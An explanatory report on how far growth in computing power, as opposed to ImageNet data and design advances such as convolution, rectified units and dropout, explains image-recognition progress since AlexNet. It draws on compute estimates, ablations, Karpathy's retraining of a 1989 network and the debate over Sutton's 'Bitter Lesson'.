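# Did Computing Power Alone Drive Progress in Image Recognition?

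## The question and the terms it uses

Image classification is the task of labeling what a photograph shows with a name from a fixed list. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won the field's main contest by a wide margin. Error rates then fell for years. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) say it is debated how much of the recent progress in machine learning came from scale and how much from better methods. Image recognition is well suited to studying this question because researchers have measured more than a hundred networks on the same test.

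Some people hold that image recognition was "brute forced", meaning that researchers applied far more computation to methods they had known for years. Others reply that computation only made progress possible, and that better network designs, which researchers found largely by trial and error, contributed roughly another factor of ten after 2012. Both positions are vaguer than they sound, and defining the terms resolves some of the disagreement but not all of it.

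### The contest and its yardstick

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her students assembled between 2007 and 2009, aiming to cover most English nouns. They gathered candidate pictures from search engines and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to confirm what each one showed. By August 2014 the collection held about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

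The annual contest, which began in 2010, uses a much smaller part of ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use since 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Some of the classes are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog.

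Each image carries exactly one correct label, even when it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, yet its answer does not match. The organisers therefore let each program name five classes per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. In symbols, let d(i, j) be 0 if the program's guess number j for image i is the true label, and 1 if it is not. Over N test images,

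top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(i, j), with j running from 1 to 5.

Top-1 error is stricter because only the network's most confident guess counts. Suppose a network is tested on four photographs and ranks their true labels first, second, fourth and ninth. Its top-1 error is 75%, since only one first guess was right. Its top-5 error is 25%, since only one true label fell outside the top five guesses.

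Top-1 and top-5 error also differ widely in practice. AlexNet's winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, while the network's top-1 error is around 37%, so a figure for one measure can't be usefully compared with a figure for the other. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial in which five untrained people attempted the top-5 task, with a median error of 19%. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two trained annotators, the better of whom had an error rate of 5.1%.

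### How a network learns, and what the learning costs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in pixel values, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each class. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too.

Training changes the weights a little at a time. The network processes an image (the forward pass), and the training program compares the output with the true label. The program then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This backward pass is called backpropagation, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a popular history, traces its wide adoption to a 1986 paper that Hinton co-wrote.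 An epoch is one run through the whole training set, and networks usually need dozens of epochs.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one network. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ FLOP per forward pass × 3 × training images × epochs

The factor of 3 counts the backward pass as well as the forward pass. At every layer, the backward pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to continue the calculation to the previous layer. Each of the two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much as the forward pass alone.

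For AlexNet, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* supplies the inputs. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each worth two operations, and the network went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, presumably from less rounded inputs. A separate estimate based on the hardware gives a similar figure. Two graphics processors (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, ran for five to six days. If they achieved a third of their top speed, they performed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The close agreement is partly luck, and OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three.

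The formula covers one training run, so it leaves out every network that the researchers trained and discarded before the one they published. This omission matters for the question of where new designs came from.

### Why the ingredients are hard to separate

Besides compute, a trained network depends on its data, its architecture and its training recipe. The architecture is the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small learned filters at every position in the image. The training recipe is everything else about training, such as the rule for adjusting the weights, the number of epochs, and the use of cropped or mirrored copies of the training pictures. In this report, algorithmic progress means improvement from better architectures and training recipes, as distinct from more compute or more data.

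In the formula, training compute is the product of the number of operations in a forward pass, the number of images and the number of epochs. The first depends on the architecture, the second on the data and the third on the training recipe. Nobody can increase a network's training compute and leave everything else alone, because the extra operations have to come from a bigger network, more images or more passes over the same images.

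Two successors to AlexNet changed both the architecture and the amount of training compute. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) introduced VGG, which took about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train by OpenAI's estimate, about 18 times as much as AlexNet. The largest of the 2015 networks called ResNets took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 21 times as much as AlexNet. Its forward pass used about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet's, and it trained for about 1.4 times as many epochs on the same images. This ResNet had a top-5 error of about 4.5%. Crediting its architecture for the improvement over AlexNet requires an estimate of what an AlexNet with 21 times the compute would have scored.

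Training recipes cause a similar problem. Researchers who publish a new architecture tend to train it with the best current recipe, then compare its score with one that an older architecture achieved with an older recipe. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) warns that unless researchers control for training methods, the gains from those methods can overshadow the differences between architectures.

The value of an idea can also depend on how much compute is available to use it. One way to score a new method is by its efficiency multiplier, which is how many times less training compute it needs to reach the same accuracy as an older one. Often this multiplier changes with the amount of compute, and the improvement is then called scale-dependent. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy with a miniature vision transformer, a more recent kind of network that cuts an image into patches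 and learns how they relate. Karpathy gave it only as much compute as a convolutional network of 1989 had used, and it did badly, although transformers are among the strongest image models at modern scale. A scale-dependent improvement has no single size, and it is hard to say whether the credit for it belongs to the idea or to the hardware that made it useful.

### Three meanings of "brute force"

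In its strictest sense, "brute force" means exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, or as many as the machine can reach, and keeps the best. Chess made this use famous. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls researchers who dismissed the search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 as "brute force". The winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, could examine over 200 million positions a second.

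Backpropagation makes it feasible to train an image network because it calculates which way to adjust the weights at each step instead of searching through every combination. AlexNet has 60 million weights, and even if each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 60 million combinations, far more than any conceivable computer could try.

People who say that image recognition was brute forced usually use the term loosely, to mean that researchers gave a known method more computation and it got better. This is a serious claim and might be true, but it needs a rule for what counts as the same method, because the extra computation has to be used for something, such as a larger network. Making every layer of AlexNet twice as wide seems to be scaling up, while rewiring the layers so that signals can skip some of them seems to be a new design. Some changes fall in between, and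 either side could claim them. The obvious example is doubling the number of layers, which could count as the old method or a new one.

The phrase can also refer to using computation to develop new methods, when researchers try many and keep what works. Google's *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (2017) puts the number of possible versions of a typical ten-layer network at about 10¹⁰. For years, people searched such possibilities by hand. According to *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), the state of the art in image classification took hundreds of researchers many years. That paper describes an automated alternative, in which a program starts with very simple models, mutates them and keeps the better ones. A 2017 blog summary with the same title calls this "brute force".

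Architecture search uses automated procedures to propose, train and compare many architectures, and it can take a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that one early example trained 12,800 networks and used about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4,000 times AlexNet's training compute, although each network used only about a third as much as AlexNet. Those networks were a small sample of the ten billion possible architectures.

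### Three versions of "compute alone"

The thesis that computing power alone drove the progress splits in a similar way, and it helps to give the versions names.

- Necessity: without the growth in computing power, researchers could not have reached the accuracy they did.
- Sufficiency: given the methods of 2012, more computing power would have been enough to reach the later accuracy, with no new architectures or recipes.
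- Discovery: computing power also produced the later methods, because researchers found them by running great numbers of experiments.

Any of these can hold without the others. Chess again provides an example, this time of sufficiency without necessity. Deep Blue's enormous search was enough to beat Kasparov. But Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, adapted a modern chess program to a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995, and estimates its rating at about 3300, compared with just under 2800 for Kasparov. A mid-1990s desktop could have beaten him if anyone had known how to program it. However, Carlini's program contains thirty years of later improvements, and its strength on old hardware doesn't show how much computation people used to find them. Large amounts of computation may still have been necessary to discover those improvements,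 even if they weren't necessary to run the program.

For images, it is easy to imagine the reverse, where no network could have reached AlexNet's accuracy on 1995 hardware, but AlexNet would have stopped improving soon after 2012 however much compute it was given. Necessity would then be true and sufficiency false. Discovery could still be true if the designs that allowed further progress came out of thousands of cheap training runs, but not if they came from a few people thinking hard about why deep networks fail to train.

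Each version of the question needs different evidence. To test sufficiency, researchers have to train the old architecture with far more compute and measure how well it performs. To test necessity, they have to train a network with modern methods but little compute. Neither experiment would settle the discovery version, which depends on how researchers worked and how much computation their experiments took, including the failed ones. Estimates of training compute for published networks don't include that information.

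### An order of magnitude of what?

The rival claim, that later architectures added roughly another order of magnitude, contradicts only the view that compute was sufficient. A person can accept it and still believe that compute was necessary. People who make the claim usually add that researchers found the designs by trial and error, which is also consistent with the view that compute enabled their discovery.

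The claim of a tenfold gain has no unit. If the unit is error, a tenfold gain on AlexNet's top-5 error of 15.3% would mean an error of about 1.5%, but the 2015 ResNet, at 4.5%, had cut the error by a factor of only 3.4. If the unit is training compute, the claim means that training became ten times more efficient. A published estimate puts the saving at 44-fold by 2020, but that figure does not separate architectures from everything else that improved.

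Even "ten times less compute" is ambiguous, because the ratio depends on the accuracy at which the networks are compared. The ratio is finite and fairly modest if a new network only has to match AlexNet's old score. It may be enormous if AlexNet has to match the new network's score, and Erdil and Besiroglu point out that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to perform as well as today's best.

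## Why the 2012 network won: computing power, data and design

The best evidence for brute force predates AlexNet and comes from handwritten digits. By 2010, MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of single digits, had been a standard test for more than a decade, and its top-ranked methods had become increasingly elaborate. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether the elaboration was necessary. They took the plainest kind of neural network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and trained it with ordinary backpropagation on a GPU, which did the work about 40 times faster than a standard processor.

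The best network built by Cireşan and colleagues had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training, it misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier results, both from convolutional networks. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, although they expected the most successful future methods to combine the two.

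The margin was only four digits, and the network was simpler than the way it was trained. At the start of every epoch, the program distorted all the training images by rotating them, stretching them and adding elastic warps that imitate the wobble of a hand. The network therefore rarely trained on the same picture twice, and Cireşan and colleagues say this is why it did not memorise the training set despite having 12 million weights. Still, the elastic warps dated from 2003 and backpropagation from the 1980s, so the result counts as "brute force" if that means giving known methods more computation.

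Convolutional networks had also run on GPUs before AlexNet. Cireşan and colleagues cite one from 2005, with a modest speed-up, and others from 2009 that ran about a hundred times faster than on ordinary processors. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others trained on GPUs in Switzerland, won four image recognition contests. Hsu (2025) notes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a Computer History Museum history, that these contests used smaller datasets and did not change the direction of the field.

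According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the compute used to train milestone machine learning systems doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. This timing fits the view that computing power drove progress, but progress could also have driven the growth in compute, since researchers use more of it on a method once it starts to work.

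### AlexNet, layer by layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe their network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which first appeared in December 2012. The network takes a patch of a photograph, 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, and passes it through eight layers with learned weights. The weight counts below come from multiplying the layer sizes.

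| Layer | Filters or units | Size of each filter | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | – | 37.7 million |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | – | 16.8 million |
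| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | – | 4.1 million |

A filter is a small block of weights. The first layer moves each of its 96 filters across the image four pixels at a time. At every stop, it multiplies the pixels underneath by the filter's weights and adds up the results, so the output is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. After training, most of these filters respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. The second layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on, so later layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. After layers 1, 2 and 5, a pooling step shrinks the grid of outputs by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. In the last three layers, every unit connects to every output of the layer before, and the network converts the final 1,000 numbers into probabilities for the 1,000 classes.

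The five convolutional layers hold about 4% of the weights but account for about 90% of the arithmetic, because the network reuses each filter at many positions. Layer 2 applies its 307,200 weights at 27 × 27 = 729 positions, which takes 224 million multiply-and-add steps. Layer 6 has over a hundred times as many weights but uses each of them once per image, which takes 38 million steps. GPUs are well suited to this repetitive, parallel work.

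The two GPUs were Nvidia GTX 580 cards, made for video games. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky put half the filters on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. This is why the filters in layer 2 received only 48 of the 96 outputs from layer 1. At the 40-fold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues measured on an older card, the training run of five to six days would have taken more than a year on one ordinary processor. By Hsu's account, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

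That supports the claim that compute was necessary, but rival teams could buy the same cards. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a University of Amsterdam team used a GPU to train the classifier for its 2011 localisation entry, which relied on an older type of method.

### Old parts and new parts

Most of AlexNet's design was old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989, and pooling and distorted training images were also established practice. Understanding AI finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s, the main one being size. A LeCun network from 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

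Two parts were recent. One was the rectified linear unit, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton took from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum x through some fixed function. The usual choice had been tanh(x), which flattens out for large positive or negative sums. Where the curve is flat, a small change to a weight barely changes the output, so backpropagation has little to work with and learning slows down. The rectified unit uses

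f(x) = max(0, x)

which keeps the same slope however large x becomes. In a test on a collection of small images called CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh units. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

A sixfold speed-up from a change of formula saves a researcher about as much time as a sixfold faster processor, which makes hardware's contribution hard to separate. Anyone who looks only at the size of the network would mistake the speed-up for extra compute.

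The other recent part was dropout, which Hinton's group had made public that summer. It reduced overfitting, where a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Without it, AlexNet overfitted substantially. During training, the program set the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with probability one half, choosing afresh for every image. Each unit therefore had to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units, because it could not rely on particular ones. At test time all the units were used, with their outputs halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed.

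Random cropping also reduced overfitting. The program cut 224-pixel patches from 256-pixel images and mirrored some of them, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048, though many were near-duplicates. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that without this they would have had to use much smaller networks. So without the two measures against overfitting, one an older technique and the other a few months old, the team could not have used its extra computing power on a network this large.

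### What each part contributed

An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed. The AlexNet paper gives several such comparisons, mostly on the 2010 contest data, in percentage points of error saved:

| Component | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in layers 1 to 4, spread over two GPUs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalisation, which damps a unit when neighbouring filters respond strongly | 1.4 | 1.2 |
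| Pooling regions that overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Random shifts of colour and brightness in training | over 1 | – |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | about 2 | – |

The first row is the closest the paper comes to testing scale. The smaller network had half as many filters in its first four layers, needed a little over half the arithmetic and fitted on one card, yet its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher. A single full-size AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the 2012 data, so the one-card version would presumably have scored around 19.4%. The runner-up that year scored 26.2%, so AlexNet would have won comfortably with about half its compute.

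The other rows don't explain the win either. No single design choice in the table is worth more than about two points, and the numbers can't be added up because the value of one component may depend on the others. Dropout and cropping were probably more important, but the paper gives no error rate for a network without dropout or for one without cropping, and says only that such networks overfitted. Removing a convolutional layer lowers accuracy even though it hardly reduces the number of weights, which suggests that depth itself matters.

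Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found that their results improved as they enlarged the network and trained it for longer, and they expected further improvement "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This prediction, which people often quote in favour of brute force, is close to the claim that compute was sufficient, but it also depends on more data. In an epilogue to the paper's 2017 reprint, they credited the later fall in error to better hardware, more hidden layers and "a host of technical advances".

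### The contest results and AlexNet's three error rates

The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. A program first summarised each image using features that people had designed, such as counts of edge directions in small patches. A comparatively simple classifier, the only part that learned from the labels, then used those summaries to tell the 1,000 classes apart. AlexNet replaced both stages with one network that learned from raw pixels.

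| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and two universities | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |

These figures cover entries that used only the contest's training images. The older approach seems to have stalled by 2012. That year's runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, and Xerox's error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%, although the organisers had replaced 90 of the classes between the two contests.

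AlexNet's 2012 error is reported as 18.2%, 16.4% or 15.3%, and all three are correct because they describe different combinations of networks. A single network had an error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%, because networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes. The team also pre-trained two networks, each with an extra convolutional layer, on all 15 million images that ImageNet contained in autumn 2011, then adapted them to the contest's classes. Averaging these two with the original five gave 15.3%.

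Comparisons often mix up AlexNet's different error rates. The entry with 15.3% error used more than ten times as many labelled images as the runner-up, which had 26.2% error, so the fair comparison is between the runner-up and the AlexNet entry with 16.4% error. The estimate of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet's training covers only the single network with 18.2% error. The 16.4% entry took about five times as much computation.

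Was the result a break with the past? AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measured how many years of progress at the previous rate the 2012 result represented, and looked for a jump of more than ten years. It found none. The answer depends on how one measures progress:

- about 3 years ahead of trend on the raw error rate
- about 4 years on the logarithm of the error rate
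- about 6 years on its reciprocal, 1/error

The first figure follows from the winning error rates, which fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At the earlier rate, the second fall would have taken 9.4 / 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years, or 2.9 years more than expected. Under the other two measures, a fall from 2% to 1% is a bigger step than one from 50% to 49%, which AI Impacts considers more realistic.

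However, AI Impacts acknowledges that the "previous rate" is a line through two points. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the same arithmetic would put AlexNet about 8 years ahead on the raw error rate and about 14 years ahead on the reciprocal, which is well past the ten-year threshold. The finding is therefore only weak evidence against treating 2012 as a miracle. It also has little bearing on the cause, since new hardware could produce a sudden drop as easily as a new idea could.

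### A larger computer with a different design

A Google project from the same period helps test the idea that whoever had the most computing power would win. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with one billion weights for three days on 16,000 processor cores across 1,000 machines. The network learned to compress and reconstruct 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its units came to respond strongly to faces, and others responded to cats.

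The team then trained the network further on labelled images from a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 classes. The network's first guess was right 19.2% of the time, compared with 16.1% without the YouTube stage and 16.7% for the best earlier result. A variant of AlexNet got 32.6% on the same version, though the images were split slightly differently between training and testing. By then a method without neural networks had also passed Google's result, with 21.9%.

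Core counts don't convert neatly into FLOP, and machines in a cluster lose time communicating with one another, but Google's team almost certainly had at least as much computing power as a student with two gaming cards. The two networks also differed in design and training. Google's network looked at small regions of the image, as AlexNet's did, but it learned separate weights for every position instead of sharing filters across positions, which brought its total to a billion weights. Its main training stage also used no labels. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it does rule out the simplest brute-force explanation, that the size of the network and the computer decides the outcome.

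### ImageNet as the rival explanation

The missing ingredient may instead have been labelled pictures. The 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper tends to support this view. Its prologue says that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation", but its epilogue calls only ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient".

Image datasets became much larger. Fei-Fei Li's previous collection, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 images. PASCAL VOC, the main contest before ImageNet's, had 19,737 images in 20 classes in 2010. The first ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, 74 times as many images as PASCAL VOC.

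Few people expected ImageNet to help. One of Li's mentors told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. She first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to check the images, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years. Crowdsourcing, with three people checking each picture in the final collection, cut that to two years. When the team published ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster session instead of a talk. Building ImageNet depended on search engines and an online market for small jobs, neither of which existed when LeCun built his digit readers. It did not depend on faster processors for training networks.

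But data alone was not enough. Teams using the older methods had the same 1.2 million training images in 2010 and 2011, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. Computing power would not have been enough without the data either. AlexNet overfitted badly even on ImageNet until its designers added dropout and random crops, so a network with 60 million weights would very likely have memorised the pictures in a collection the size of PASCAL VOC. In Hsu's summary, neural networks, big datasets and GPUs each depended on the others.

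One result directly measures how much more images helped AlexNet. A single network pre-trained on the full 15 million images had an error of 16.6%, against 18.2% without pre-training. This gain of 1.6 points is about the same as the gain from averaging five networks. But the pre-trained network also had an extra layer, and training on 15 million images takes much more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data either.

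The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds that the shared contest drove progress, because every group trained on the same images and faced the same test, and that a large collection of images doesn't drive progress by itself. This helps explain why AlexNet persuaded the field when DanNet's wins had not, but it is less useful for explaining why AlexNet was accurate.

### Retraining a network from 1989

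In 2022, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy recreated LeCun's 1989 network to test how much later methods would have helped it. The original had 9,760 weights and learned to read handwritten digits from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. By the formula for training compute, the 1989 run used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training a single AlexNet took nearly eight million times as much.

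The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy made a substitute by shrinking MNIST digits. LeCun's network had misread 5.0% of its 2,007 test digits, and the copy misread 4.09%. Karpathy then modernised the training recipe in steps, each building on the one before:

| Step | Epochs | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Modern way of scoring errors (cross-entropy) | 23 | 4.38% |
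| Modern rule for adjusting weights (AdamW) | 23 | 3.59% |
| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% |

The number of misread digits fell from 82 to 32, with the same training images and a network of the same size. Running the finished network took no extra compute, but training it took about three and a half times as much, because the new version had 80 epochs of training instead of 23. Karpathy also trained the original version for longer and found no substantial improvement, so the extra compute helped only in combination with the newer recipe.

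More data also helped. With 50,000 training images and the 1989 recipe, the error fell to 2.74%, although that run lasted 100 epochs and used about 30 times the original training compute. Combining the larger set with the modern recipe reduced the error to 1.25%.

Some modern ideas did little at this size. Replacing tanh with rectified units in the original network brought no substantial gain in accuracy. Rectified units, like the miniature vision transformer Karpathy tried in the same exercise, seem to help only at larger scale. Karpathy concluded that a visitor to 1989 would soon run out of ways to improve the network and need a bigger computer.

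The exercise is good evidence against the view that methods hardly mattered, since better training more than halved the error and the extra computation would have taken LeCun only another week or so. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because digits are far easier to classify, and no training method would have taught a network with 9,760 weights to tell 120 breeds of dog apart.

### "Old methods more vigorously"

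The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky repeatedly had the same disagreement in a debate that began in 2008 about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. Hanson argued that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architectures deserve little of the credit. Yudkowsky thought algorithms mattered far more, and guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

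*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, scores both men's predictions and sides with Hanson on this one. It argues that writing AlexNet's code for GPUs, which let the team train a much larger network in about a week, mattered more than any particular algorithm. In the comments, the author adds that AlexNet used convolution, rectified units and backpropagation, all of which predated it.

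One commenter argues that if someone had sent modern AI chips back to 2008, researchers would still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, though perhaps fewer than it actually took, because experiments would have run faster. Most research time goes into deciding what to try, writing the code and interpreting the results. If someone had sent back the key papers instead, the commenter thinks people would have got a long way on the hardware they had or could build.

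Another reader objects that the post gives Hanson too much credit. Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to type in the world's facts by hand, which is nearly the opposite of how AlexNet learned.

The thought experiment is about language models, but it can also be applied to AlexNet. Researchers in 2008 with a pair of GTX 580s would have had convolution, backpropagation and random crops, but not dropout, the 2010 work on rectified units, or ImageNet, which came out in 2009. The digit results of Cireşan and colleagues suggest that these researchers would quickly have learned how well large networks do on small problems. They would then have run out of labelled photographs, which faster chips could not have supplied.

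Sending the AlexNet paper and the ImageNet images back in time seems more useful than sending hardware. The card that Cireşan and colleagues used, a GTX 280, was already on sale in 2008. A smaller AlexNet trained for some weeks on a few of those cards might well have beaten the methods of the day, since halving the filters reduced accuracy so little. But without GPUs, each attempt would have needed a cluster or a year's wait. The post's author concedes part of this in the discussion, saying they would probably choose the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer over the hardware.

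## Whether computing power can replace built-in knowledge of images

AlexNet depended heavily on convolution, which is easy to overlook because the researchers of 2008 in that thought experiment already had it. Convolution builds two assumptions about images into a network before training begins. The first, locality, is that useful patterns are small enough to detect from a few neighbouring pixels. The second is that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere, so the network applies the same filters across the whole image. If a network without these assumptions could do as well given enough computation, that would be much stronger evidence for brute force than AlexNet alone.

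### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that general methods which make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin. His argument starts from cost. The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers mostly work as if they will never have more of it than they have now. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Then, in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available. Sutton bases the lesson on four observations:

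1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision programs searched for edges or "generalized cylinders" (simple solids used to model objects), or computed SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. He says the field has discarded all these methods, and that modern networks use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

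The contest results fit this account, since AlexNet learned from raw pixels and beat programs with hand-designed features. Learned features also worked better than hand-designed ones where the two were similar. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) notes that convolutional networks learn first-layer filters much like Gabor filters, which are standard hand-designed edge detectors, but that replacing the learned filters with actual Gabor filters makes the network perform worse.

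Sutton praises modern networks that use convolution, but convolution contains the kind of knowledge he warns against. He ends by listing things that researchers should stop building into their programs, including simple ways to think about space and symmetries. Convolution builds in both, because it depends on which pixels are neighbours and treats a shifted pattern as the same pattern.

### Brooks's reply and Nielsen's notes

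The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, starting with convolution. People designed the front end of convolutional networks to handle objects that can appear anywhere in an image. Brooks thought that making a network learn to do this would require "many orders of magnitude" more computation, though he gave no calculation.

Brooks also argued that deep learning shifts human effort more than it eliminates it. People still choose the architecture and the training regime, and they collect and label the pictures. One of his examples is colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under changing light. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could build colour constancy into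 the network or assemble an enormous training set that teaches it. Brooks counts both as adding knowledge, and he wants researchers to compare methods by all the resources they use, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Michael Nielsen, who wrote rough notes on Sutton's essay as a self-described outsider, had trouble with the word "ultimately". It could mean 5 years or 100, so it doesn't help anyone choose a method for the next decade. He pointed out that Deep Blue combined its massive search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many based on expert chess knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton, but Nielsen guessed that Deep Blue would have easily beaten any such system in 1997. He believed that the best image networks still used image-specific ideas, and he thought that papers which did without them "seem like stunts".

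Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems to me to explain why convolution has lasted.

 The fact that a shifted cat is still a cat is certain, and a line of algebra is enough to express it.

Sutton has since hardened his position. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why researchers shouldn't start from human knowledge and add scalable methods afterwards. Sutton answered that nothing in principle makes this bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the first approach. Convolution seems to be a counterexample, since researchers started from it in 1989 and kept scaling it up for three decades. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news report,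 Sutton went further in a July 2026 talk and classed even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as contents of our particular world, which a program should discover for itself. By that standard, researchers shouldn't build in convolution either.

Brooks and Sutton agree on most of the history. Both accept that learned features beat hand-made ones, and neither disputes that people invented convolution. Much of their disagreement is over definitions, because Sutton treats convolution as part of a general method and Brooks treats it as human knowledge of images. But they also have a factual disagreement about the future. If learning without convolution needed 1,000 times as much computing power, that power would have to double about ten times. Brooks cites computer architects who see the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty, in which case ten doublings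 would take two centuries instead of a decade.

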